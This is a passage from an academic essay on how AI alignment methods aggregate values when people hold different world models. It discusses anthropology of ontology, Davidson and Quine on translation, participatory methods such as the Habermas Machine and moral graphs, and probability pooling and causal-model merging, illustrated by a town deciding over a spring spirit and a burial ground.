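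Anthropologists have also disputed whether these are differences between worlds. At Manchester in 2008, they debated the motion *Ontology is just another word for culture*, and the debate was published under that title (Carrithers, Candea and colleagues, 2010). Michael Carrithers and Matei Candea spoke for the motion, and Karen Sykes and Holbraad against it. The motion was ambiguous. In *Ontology is (just?) another word for culture* (2010), Candea recalls that worried friends called the position untenable but disagreed about what it was, and that one took it for a strong claim that there are many ontologies.

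There is a serious case against treating "culture" and "ontology" as equivalent. The word "culture" suggests that people have different views of a single nature. Heywood cites Marilyn Strathern's work on the Hageners of Papua New Guinea, who do not divide the world into raw nature and human culture. Anyone who explains this as a feature of Hagen culture is using a division that the Hageners lack.

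Graeber argues against the ontological turn. Its supporters do not claim that water runs uphill anywhere, or that tapirs would live in villages if no Amerindian had ever said so. Each of their worlds therefore exists only in relation to the people who describe it, which Graeber regards as an extreme form of idealism, in which ideas produce reality. He prefers a single reality that no theory fully captures. This seems the better position, because it allows that Ana's spirit may or may not exist, whatever anybody thinks. Accepting a single reality does not make the differences between world models any smaller.

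Quine's work supports the claim that restating a statement changes it. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The word might mean a rabbit, a connected part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing will not settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at the other two. Quine concludes that several translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with one another. In a passage that Davidson quotes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Quine writes that "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" when we understand it.

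But Quine's problem arises as much between neighbours as between people on different continents, so it is not evidence that people live in separate worlds. It also doesn't justify choosing a translation because it is convenient, since every rival manual has to fit everything the speakers would say. Translating Ana's word for the spirit as "the health of the spring" would fail this test, as the salt translation did once the town could filter the water.

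Davidson argues against the last premise, that no third vocabulary could express both ontologies. He holds that people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a radically different scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Philosophers who believe in such schemes say that a scheme organises the world or fits experience. Davidson replies that we organise a cupboard by arranging the things in it, so speakers who organise the world differently must already pick out many of the same things. He also says that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so talk of fitting experience adds nothing to the idea of a scheme that is true but untranslatable. He rejects that idea too, because he thinks we don't understand truth apart from translation. To explain when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the condition in our own words.

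Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. Suppose a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its second mast further back. The companion probably uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the boat. We can conclude this only by assuming that the companion is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Evidence cannot settle whether any remaining difference lies in concepts or in beliefs. Davidson concludes that we cannot intelligibly say either that conceptual schemes differ or that everyone shares one.

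Davidson's argument works well against total untranslatability. It is also relevant to the jaguar myth. Davidson observes that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system on which to plot them, and the host and guest in the myth face the same gourd. The argument is much less helpful for Ana and Chen, because Chen already understands the word "spirit" and lacks only a variable that would settle whether the spirit has left.

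### Witchcraft among the Azande

The Azande of central Africa are the standard hard case because their witchcraft beliefs are coherent, practical and, to most outsiders, plainly false. Evans-Pritchard writes in *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of a 1937 book, that witches "as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist". He then shows how much the Azande and the outsider have in common. When an old granary falls on people resting in its shade, the Azande know that termites ate the supports and that the people were escaping the heat. Witchcraft explains why it fell while those people were under it. An outsider calls that a coincidence and seeks no further explanation. The Azande call witchcraft the "second spear", comparing it to the spear a hunter plunges into an animal that another hunter has already struck.

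The Azande's world model contains the outsider's variables and one more, witchcraft, which they use to answer a question that the outsider does not ask. Evans-Pritchard never found a translation for this variable, but he learnt to use it, and after a while he did so as spontaneously as the Azande.

The philosopher Peter Winch objected in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) to the verdict that witches cannot exist. According to Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch held that what counts as real "shows itself in the sense that language has", and that Evans-Pritchard was wrong to measure magic by the standards of science. Zande rites may express an attitude to misfortune and offer ways to deal with resentment and carry on, rather than being failed attempts to control events. Winch still insisted that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent of them.

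Mounce (1973), in a reply also titled *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts that science is not automatically the measure of magic, but argues that this shows only that magic *may* have its own notion of reality. To find out whether it does, one has to look at what the Azande do. To learn whether a neighbour has put bad medicine on a roof, they decide which answer a fowl's death will mean, then give the fowl poison. They check the answer by poisoning a second fowl with the question reversed. If an oracle proves wrong, they say that the poison was bad, the operator was unclean or sorcery interfered. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard on the same habit of explaining the failure of one mystical notion by another. Mounce compares the double test to checking the reliability of a witness, which makes sense only if there is a fact to find out.

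Mounce is more convincing than Winch about oracles, but Winch's reading fits other parts of the evidence. Evans-Pritchard found that the Azande single out witchcraft among the causes of a death because it is the one they can act on, and that they laugh at anyone who blames witchcraft for their own lie.

The choice between the two readings matters when combining values. Suppose a householder wants a neighbour to answer for the fallen granary. On Winch's reading the householder may want to mend a quarrel, and a council could help without believing in witches. On Mounce's reading the householder wants the person who caused the injury to answer for it, and an outsider will think the neighbour innocent. Winch's symbolic reading is easier to accommodate, but the householder might well reject it. The stakes can be high. Evans-Pritchard mentions that the Azande could kill a man whom the oracles had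 named as a witch.

### Choosing words for Ana's value

A clerk recording why Ana gives the dam 0 could write that the dam would drive out the spirit, that Ana believes it would, or that the spring has cultural value to her. The first wording commits the town to the spirit's existence. The second may not be neutral, since Heywood reports the objection that calling a claim a belief implies that it is mistaken, especially if the next line gives Chen's litres as plain fact. The third records a different concern, because a museum about the spring might preserve its cultural value but would not stop the dam from driving out the spirit.

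The anthropologists and philosophers would give the clerk different advice. Viveiros de Castro's approach favours keeping Ana's own statement and using it to question the town's categories, but gives no way to weigh her 0 against Chen's 10. Holbraad and Pedersen would have the town ask what it means by "damage" before it draws up the options. Graeber would let Chen say openly that there is no spirit, and let Ana try to persuade him that there is one. Evans-Pritchard would side with Chen. If Davidson is right, the clerk doesn't have to class the disagreement as one of belief, so the town would be choosing to treat Ana as misinformed.

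Any vocabulary for the hidden variables therefore favours one side, though a town can reduce this bias by recording each reason in its owner's words. The statement "The dam would flood the spring" favours nobody, since all three residents accept it. De la Cadena and Turpo needed only that kind of agreement to oppose the same mine.

Even a list of actions can favour one world model. Ana may see a great difference between building the weir and building it after asking the spirit's permission. An engineer who shares Chen's world model sees these as one option, and will list them as one unless someone asks Ana.

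## Everyday language as the common vocabulary of AI alignment methods

Several AI projects ask people what they care about and collect the answers as sentences. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to shape AI systems. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that almost all the teams had built variations on Pol.is, an online platform where participants submit statements and vote on each other's. Software then picks out the statements with broad support. If two people vote for "the AI should respect the dead", such a method counts two votes for one value without checking whether their world models contain the same things. These methods therefore use English as the shared ontology, usually without any argument that it is adequate.

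### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, takes one person's paragraph and one candidate and predicts how far that person would agree. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots. Participants then rank the leading candidates themselves and criticise the winner. The models use the criticisms to draft revised statements,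 and the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the experiments, which had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was moderate, with a little over 56% preferring the AI's version, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Discussants' views often converged, which could reflect better understanding or the persuasiveness of a well-written statement.

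Like own-model scores, each person's predicted ranking in the simulated election reflects that person's own view of the candidates, and nobody has to translate one person's hidden variables into another's. Its candidates, however, are sentences, whereas in the spring example they are a dam and a weir. Ana and Chen agree on what a dam would do to the water, but they might take the same sentence to mean different things. They would have little chance to notice, because participants never talk to each other directly.

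Selecting sentences by predicted agreement could favour wording that each reader can interpret differently. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but warn that in much larger groups the same procedure might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

### Constitutions and values cards

Unlike a group statement, which only has to win agreement, a *constitution* also has to guide a model's behaviour. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, and the developers train on those comparisons. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on such principles through Pol.is. The participants contributed more than 1,100 statements, and the organisers turned those with broad support into a constitution.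 Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on it showed less social bias, across nine dimensions, than a model trained on the company's own principles. They found that the two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

These results describe the model's behaviour and don't show whether the voters had agreed on anything. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the popular statements included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They ask whether two people who upvote such a statement hold the same value. One of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Everyone can vote for that because it leaves the model to decide what is good.

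Klingefjord and colleagues proposed a different method, the *moral graph*, as one of OpenAI's ten projects. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering, and condensed the interview into a short list called a *values card*. Another step merged cards that seemed to express the same value. GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one card to another, and participants voted on whether the person in the story had become wiser. Each majority for "yes" added a link to the graph.

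The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and 89% of participants thought their own card's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a convincing story from GPT-4 could sway the voters, and they had not yet tested a model trained on the graph.

Values cards separate some meanings that a single word combines. "Honesty" can become one card about matching claims to the evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and a third about whether one's words fit one's authentic self. But the process can still lose a hidden variable. One participant answered the abortion question by writing that the baby "feels pain and has a soul". After several more questions, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected twice that encouraging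 people in other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot answered that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which was odd because the project's purpose was to guide a shared model.

The participant had been talking about the soul of an unborn child, but the card was about a believer's loyalty to a religion, which an atheist can recognise without believing in souls. This is the same problem as the clerk's, with "religious adherence" in place of "cultural value". The new wording made the value easier to combine with other people's by changing what the value was about.

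### Later work and the assumption of shared meaning

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tried to make these methods larger and easier to take part in. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then treating the tables' statements as the opinions for the next round. People could inspect the statements at every level, but each new level would summarise summaries, so the special sense one table gave a word could easily be lost. Participants in mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back, and their attention is limited, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative then has to know what its owner meant by a word well enough to argue over it with others.

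*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as its aim.

Another response is to stop looking for a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population does. These approaches avoid forcing a compromise, but they still define diversity by the answers people would give, so two people who give the same answer for different reasons count as agreeing.

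Researchers who teach AI systems explicit value systems openly state that they assume a shared vocabulary. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, assume near-consensus on what value labels mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that this assumption could fail for "fairness", which may mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of work.

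Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also provide a way to measure the consensus. Take a set of pairs of behaviours and one proposed ranking of how well each behaviour fits a label. Let $d_j$ be the share of pairs that person $j$ would rank differently under that label. For $n$ people, the *coherence* of the proposed ranking is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j,$$

which equals 1 when everyone ranks every pair in the proposed way. They assume that some shared ranking comes close to 1. Here, at least, the claim that people mean the same thing is open to testing.

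### What a language model knows about spirits

There is still a good argument for relying on language, and it offers a way to avoid Wentworth's choice between planning with a person's mistaken world model and planning with a better one. A language model trained on human text has learnt how believers talk about spirits, and it can use that knowledge whether or not spirits exist. Told that a guardian spirit lives in the spring, it can suggest what might matter to Ana, such as asking permission, making offerings or keeping the water flowing, and then ask her which apply. De Blanc's map had to assign the spirit's state a value from the structure of two models, without asking her.

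People manage in much the same way. Evans-Pritchard learnt to use Zande explanations of misfortune without believing in witches, and people who disagree about souls draw up leases, treaties and funeral arrangements together. When a misunderstanding matters, somebody usually acts on it, somebody else complains, and they sort it out. If Davidson is right, we couldn't understand other people without assuming that they mostly share our beliefs, so a few mismatched words shouldn't make understanding hopeless.

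The Habermas Machine gives this argument some support. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election, which depends on predicting a person's ranking from a single paragraph, did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. But general knowledge of language was not enough. A small, dated model that DeepMind had trained on participants' rankings predicted them better than a large model without that training. That comparison is from 2024, and current models may well do better without the training. Tessler and colleagues also warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who struggle to express their views, so an AI that predicts most people's views well could still make systematic errors about a minority.

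If a model does understand Ana, it can work out what she would think of each option. But it can use the word "spirit" as a quantity in a calculation that covers the whole town only if the others mean the same thing by it.

### One word with several meanings

People often use the same word for a value but mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites a study of Nigeria, Germany and Japan in which participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation. A school system could therefore fully satisfy one group without satisfying the other at all.

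Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should always behave. The researchers coded the replies by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, requested by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached a quarter. Most of those who wanted it only used words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more wanted different things. Some asked for all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, others for reliable sources or expert consensus, and others for facts that had been checked or peer reviewed. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, and some rejected political correctness if it got in the way.

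People gave these replies off the top of their heads, in 40 words on average, so someone who mentioned only experts may also want to hear all sides. The two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a reply expressed. The 49% also includes the many people who gave no definition, so the survey doesn't show how many of them would disagree if pressed.

The different replies don't have to involve different referents either. A person who trusts expert consensus and a person who distrusts it may both want the AI to report how things really are, and disagree about who knows. Their disagreement is more like the engineers' dispute over silt than like Chen's difference with Ana, but it still matters to any system trained on their ratings. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. A developer who counted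 this user's ratings as votes for truthfulness would train the model away from what most people who used the word had in mind.

When people leave a word undefined, the model uses its own default reading. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) put 14 questions to four older chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. Asked what a human is, Bard and GPT-4 offered biological and cultural definitions, among others, but all of them started from a single biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies. The chatbots also tended to name individual Western schools of thought but lump the rest together as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies".

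Similarly, a picture generator drew a tree as an isolated trunk with no visible roots, whether or not the user mentioned being from Iran, though a botanist might think first of the fungi that link a tree to its neighbours. The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once and did not intend a systematic audit. Still, their results suggest that knowing about many ontologies isn't enough, because a model may be able to describe another view when asked but otherwise work from its default.

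In work on *concept alignment*, Rane and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI has to learn which concepts a person uses before it can infer that person's values. If it wrongly assumes that the person shares its concepts, it will attribute their choices to the wrong values, and more observations of the same sort may not correct the error.

### Two people who both sign "respect the dead"

Suppose the town in the spring example has to decide what to do with the burial ground. Ben, as before, believes that the souls of the dead suffer if anyone disturbs their graves. Another resident, Dina, does not believe in souls. Her grandparents are buried there, and to her, respecting the dead means that families can visit and mourn. Both sincerely sign the statement "The town should respect the dead". When asked how well four plans fit the statement, they rank them as follows.

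| Plan | Ben | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the graves alone and keep the path open | 1st | 1st |
| Leave the graves alone but close the path for good | 2nd | 3rd |
| Move the graves, without rites, to a cemetery in town | 3rd | 2nd |
| Flood the graves | 4th | 4th |

Four plans make six pairs, and Ben and Dina disagree about only one, the choice between closing the path and moving the graves. If the town adopts Ben's ranking as the shared meaning of the phrase, it differs from Dina's on one pair in six and from Ben's on none, so its coherence is $1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6} + 0\right)$, or about 0.92. By that measure they nearly agree on what the words mean, but if the path is unsafe and the town has to close it or move the graves, it faces the one choice they disagree about.

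The Habermas Machine would probably find a statement that Ben and Dina both endorse, but their difference would come out only if one of them mentioned it in a criticism. The moral graph has a better chance of revealing it, since the interviewer asks what each of them would attend to. Dina's card might mention visits and Ben's the peace of the dead, and the graph would keep the two cards separate. But Ben's card might instead be about the town helping believers honour their beliefs, as happened with the participant who talked about the soul. That card would protect Ben's freedom to hold a ceremony but give the town no reason to leave a forgotten grave alone.

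A constitution carries the greatest risk because Ben and Dina would both vote for the principle, and a model would later apply it to plans that neither had seen. If the model reads the principle by default as being about mourners, it will recommend moving the graves on the basis of a principle Ben voted for. If it reads the principle as being about leaving remains undisturbed, Dina will lose the place she visits because of a principle she voted for.

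Asking people whether it would be better to close the path or move the graves would have exposed the difference at once. A University of Washington team in OpenAI's programme took a similar approach, testing collections of cases instead of principles as a guide for model behaviour, according to Moats and Ganguly. Cases can't cover everything, but people's judgments about them show what they mean by a phrase more reliably than their agreement to the phrase does.

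### When shared words are enough

Some tasks require people to share words but not what they mean by them. An AI that advises Ben about a funeral has to know what he means by respect, but not what Dina means. Shared words are also enough for an AI to explain Ben's objection to Dina, or to record both of their reasons in a public report. A joint declaration can also work when its signatories read it differently, for instance if its purpose is to calm a quarrel or set up a committee. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest allowing each user to have a differently adjusted assistant. This suits these tasks, but not decisions about the town's only burial ground, which residents have to share.

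Predicting how each person would judge a specific plan doesn't require people to refer to the same things with their words either. An AI can use each person's words as evidence about that person's own world model. It could estimate Ben's score for moving the graves from his statements and Dina's score from hers, then combine the scores with a rule.

A text needs shared referents when it has to settle later cases without anyone consulting the people who agreed to it. The safest way to supply them is to write the text in terms of observables. Ben and Dina could both accept "nobody may dig within 20 metres of a grave, and the path stays open", and both check whether the town had kept to it. Such a rule is a translation, and it can fail as the salt did. A machine that bored under the graves from 30 metres away might follow the rule exactly and still, in Ben's view, disturb the dead.

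Methods that give a value a single weight, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do for each cluster of people, also need shared referents. Suppose the town decides that respect for the dead counts for twice as much as cheap water. The score for closing the path would then depend on whether the AI measured respect by Ben's souls or by Dina's visitors, and it would apply the double weight to whichever it picked.

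## One world model that contains everyone's variables

An AI that can't translate people's hidden variables into shared terms could keep all of them. Its merged world model would contain Ana's spirit, Ben's souls and Chen's litres, and would assign a probability to each entity that only some residents believe in. The AI would score every option with each resident's value function, using the same probabilities for everyone, and add up the scores.

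Under this proposal, Ana's objection counts in proportion to the chance that she is right. The AI can also score plans that Ana has never heard of, which it can't do with only the scores from her own model. But the probabilities are hard to find.

### A probability for the spirit

Let $p$ be the probability that the merged model assigns to the guardian spirit's existence. For simplicity, let it assign the same probability to souls that suffer when somebody disturbs their graves. Ana and Ben score the options as they did originally in worlds where these beings exist, and as Chen does in worlds without them.

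| | Dam | Weir | No works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10(1 − p) | 8 | 10p |
| Ben | 10(1 − p) | 8 + p | 10p |
| Chen | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 30 − 20p | 24 + p | 20p |

Setting $p = 1$ gives the same totals as adding the own-model scores, and $p = 0$ gives the totals the AI reached by striking out the spirit and the souls. The dam scores higher than the weir when $30 - 20p > 24 + p$, or when $p$ is below 2/7 (about 0.29). Doing nothing never has the highest total. So a town that puts the probability at 0.25 builds the dam, and a town that puts it at 0.30 builds the weir, even if they agree about everything else.

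The merged model must also include what people would value in worlds they think impossible. The example assumes that Ana would want what Chen wants if there were no spirit, but a real Ana might find the question senseless. What Chen would want if the spirit existed is also uncertain. If Chen would then care about it as much as Ana does, the dam's total becomes $30 - 30p$ and the threshold falls to 6/31, about 0.19.

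### Pooling opinions about different propositions

One source for $p$ is the residents' own beliefs, and the simplest way to combine them is *linear pooling*, which averages people's probabilities. Ana is certain that the spirit exists. If Ben and Chen are certain that it doesn't, the average is 1/3. The average for the souls is also 1/3 if Ana and Chen reject them. The totals are then 23.3 for the dam, 24.3 for the weir and 6.7 for no works, so the weir wins narrowly.

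This average exists only if all three residents have an opinion about both entities, and Ben may never have thought about spirits in springs. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) discusses groups whose members have opinions about different propositions. A person's *agenda* is the set of propositions they assign probabilities to, and the aim is to find group probabilities for every proposition on at least one person's agenda.

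In their example, two climate scientists consider whether the sea will rise by less than 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm, or more than 2 cm over ten years. Xia gives the first range a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.3, but gives no figure for the third. Yoaav gives the second range 0.5 and the third 0.4, but gives no figure for the first. Averaging the available figures for each range gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to only 0.9. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44.

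But Xia's figures imply 0.6 for the third possibility, and Yoaav's imply 0.1 for the first. If we fill these in, the averages are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which differ from the rescaled answer even though nobody's opinion has changed. This violates Pettigrew's principle of *extension invariance*, which requires a pooling rule to give the same result with or without the missing probabilities when people's stated ones determine them. A more careful rule, which picks the consistent probabilities closest to all the stated figures, also violates the principle. With squared distances, it gives 0.14, 0.42 and 0.44 before we fill the gaps, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards.

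Extension invariance doesn't help with Ben, because his opinions about water and souls are consistent with any probability for the spirit. Pettigrew proposes filling such gaps with the least opinionated probabilities that fit what each person has said, and then pooling as usual. The least opinionated probabilities are those with the highest Shannon entropy, which is greatest when probability is spread evenly. Suppose Zayn gives 0.8 to the first of three possibilities, Zara gives 0.8 to the third, and neither says more. Each person's remaining 0.2 is split equally between the other two, and the averages are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45.

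The rule is sensible for sea levels but gives odd results for spirits. The least opinionated answer to a yes-or-no question is one half, so if Ben and Chen have never considered the spirit, the rule assigns each of them a probability of one half that it exists, and the average rises to 2/3. If the rule is also applied to the souls, the weir leads the dam by eight points instead of one. Ana would do better if her neighbours had never heard of her spirit than if they had thought about it and disagreed.

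The number also depends on how the AI words the possibilities. If it lists a calm spirit, a restless spirit, an angry spirit and no spirit, and spreads probability evenly over them, the chance that a spirit exists is 3/4.

The AI could tell Ben about the spirit and ask what he thinks. Theorists call gaining a new possibility in this way *awareness growth*. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this case because it redistributes probability among possibilities a person already had. A forecaster who gives rain and sun 50% each, and then thinks of mist, has to take probability from rain, sun or both. One proposal is to keep the old possibilities in the same ratio, so that rain and sun stay equal. That doesn't determine how much probability mist should get, or how much Ben should give the spirit, which is the number the town needs.

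Elkin and Pettigrew point out another problem, which is that a group's choice can depend on how finely its decision is described. Suppose a group is deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*. If the description has only one state of the world, the group prefers the cinema. If it separates the case where the film is a nature documentary from the case where it is about a casino heist, the pooled probabilities favour staying at home. The preference reverses because of a general conflict between pooling beliefs and respecting unanimous preferences. Still finer descriptions can flip it back and forth.

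The natural remedy is a merged model that tries to describe the world in enough detail to include everything any member cares about. Elkin and Pettigrew think this isn't feasible, since even the value of being caught in the rain depends on the size of the drops, their temperature and one's shoes. The list of variables may be short enough to write out for three residents and one spring, but an AI with millions of users would face the full difficulty.

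### Evidence that only one person has

Averaging also ignores people's reasons for their beliefs. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) treats the group as a single agent that should use all its members' evidence. Suppose two jurors each start with a probability of 50% that the defendant is guilty, notice different things, and each arrive at 75%. Their average is 75%. But they have independent evidence pointing the same way, so the group should be more confident than either of them, and Dietrich's formula gives 90%.

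The jurors don't have to describe what they noticed. They need only report their probabilities before and after. If $q_i(H)$ is member $i$'s earlier probability for a hypothesis $H$, $\pi_i(H)$ is the later one, and $q(H)$ is the group's own starting probability, then the group's final probability is

$$\pi(H) \propto q(H) \prod_i \frac{\pi_i(H)}{q_i(H)},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities of the rival hypotheses add up to 1.

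Members may hold beliefs about different sets of events, called their *domains*. One juror may notice a suspicious smile while the others have no concept of one. In Dietrich's account, the group then accepts the observer's judgement of how likely the smile would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent, partly because the others may be unable to assess something they didn't see and couldn't have described.

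Suppose Ana once gave the spirit a probability of 0.5, and her experiences at the spring raised it to 0.9, while Ben and Chen had no relevant experiences. By the formula, Ana's experiences multiply the group's odds on the spirit by nine. Suppose Ben's experiences among the graves also multiply the group's odds on the souls by nine. A group that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.9, one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.01 ends at about 0.08. The group favors the dam only if the starting probability is below about 0.04.

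Chen might object that anyone who grew up in the town would feel something at the spring, whether or not a spirit lived there, so Ana's experiences are no evidence of one. Dietrich's rule doesn't allow for this objection. Deferring to the observer makes sense for the smile, since all the jurors agree that defendants have faces and that guilt sometimes shows in them. Deferring concedes much more when people disagree about what could have caused the experience.

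The formula has three other limits. Every member must assign probabilities to the hypotheses at issue, so the formula can combine people who have different evidence but not people whose models lack one another's entities. It also excludes probabilities of zero, so it can't be used if Chen is certain that there is no spirit. Finally, the group still needs a starting probability. Dietrich suggests spreading probability evenly, appointing someone to choose, or pooling the members' own starting probabilities, and regards the first two as somewhat arbitrary and undemocratic.

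### Merging causal models

To compare the dam with the weir, the AI also has to know what each would do to the spirit. A *causal model* lists variables and gives rules for how some of them depend on others, which we can draw as arrows. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that averaging probabilities can destroy causal information. For example, if two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent but disagree about how likely each one is, their averaged probabilities will make the two dependent.

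Averaging has a similar effect in the spring example. Ana believes in the spirit but not the souls, Ben believes in the souls but not the spirit, and Chen believes in neither. The average gives each entity a probability of 1/3 and gives the combination of both zero. The spirit and the souls therefore exclude each other in the averaged model, even if none of the residents thinks the two are related. If the AI later found evidence for the spirit, it would become less worried about the souls Ben believes in.

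Bradley and colleagues therefore combine the arrows first and the probabilities second, but a majority vote on arrows can produce a circle, which causal models normally forbid. In their example, an aid agency consults three experts on famine. One thinks that crop yields affect famine and famine affects political conflict. Another thinks that famine affects conflict and conflict affects crop yields. The third thinks that conflict affects crop yields and crop yields affect famine. Each arrow gets two votes, so the majority accepts all three, and together they form a circle.

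They prove that this is a general problem. With three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any set of circle-free models,
- always return a circle-free model,
- decide each arrow only by the judgements on that arrow, without favouring either yes or no,
- avoid letting one fixed expert decide everything.

If the experts agree on the order of events in time, their arrows cannot form a circle, because they all point forwards. Requiring a large majority for each arrow also prevents circles, but with four variables each arrow needs the support of more than three quarters of the experts, and few arrows may get it. Deciding on the arrows one at a time avoids circles as well, but it gives power to whoever chooses the order of the decisions.

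All of this assumes that the experts share one list of variables, but Ana and Chen disagree about what belongs on that list. Newer work often makes the same assumption. For example, *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) averages the outputs of several algorithms over one fixed set of variables.

*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) describes a way to merge causal models that can contain different variables. For each variable that two models share, it tests whether one model is at least as detailed as the other about that variable's causes. The more detailed model may add steps between the shared variables, but it has to agree about how those variables affect one another. Two models are *compatible* if, for every shared variable, at least one of them passes this test. It doesn't have to be the same model each time. The merged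 model takes each shared variable's rule from the more detailed model, and takes any variable that appears in only one model from that model.

They illustrate this with domestic violence. One expert traces how arrest policy affects violence, calls to the police and arrests. Another traces how arrests affect repeated violence through formal and informal sanctions. If the experts agree about the parts their models share, the merged model traces the effects of policy through to repeated violence. The models of two of the famine experts can't be merged this way, because one expert thinks that conflict causes famine directly and the other thinks it does so only through crop yields.

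Ana's and Chen's models are compatible because they agree about the variables they share, which are the works, the water level and the litres. Only Ana's model contains the spirit, so the merged model includes it along with her beliefs about what would drive it out. The rule preserves every conclusion that either model supports about its own variables, so the merged model treats it as a fact that the dam expels the spirit, which amounts to $p = 1$. The rule suits experts who have each left out some details, since a crop scientist who omits food prices isn't denying that food has a price, but Chen's omission of the spirit may well be a denial that it exists.

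Alrajeh and colleagues also assume that experts who use the same name for a variable mean the same thing, but as we have seen, this can fail for a phrase like "respect the dead". *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) builds causal graphs from several documents and then merges them, grouping variables whose representations inside a language model are similar. It still describes deciding whether two variables can be merged as a challenging problem.

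### Never considered, or considered and rejected

Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, give each expert a *focus set* for every variable, containing the variables that the expert considered as possible influences on it. Suppose one chemist has studied how temperature affects a reaction, and another has studied how temperature affects the production of one of its ingredients. The method of Alrajeh and colleagues treats the absence of an arrow as a disagreement and does not merge the two models. Focus sets show that the arrows are missing because neither chemist considered the effect that the other studied.

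One model *can explain* another about a variable under three conditions. Both must allow the variable the same possible values. The first model's expert must have considered everything the second's did. And for every result the second model gives when we fix the variables its expert considered, the first model must give the same result in some background circumstances. The merged model then uses the first model's rule for that variable.

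Suppose Chen thinks that illness breaks out in the town exactly when the drains fail, while Ana thinks that it breaks out when the drains fail or a spirit has left. How their models should be combined depends on why Chen left out the spirit.

If Chen never considered spirits, Chen's focus set for illness contains only the drains, while Ana's contains the drains and the spirit. Ana's model reproduces all of Chen's results if we assume the spirit has always been present. Ana's model can therefore explain Chen's, so the merged model adopts Ana's rule.

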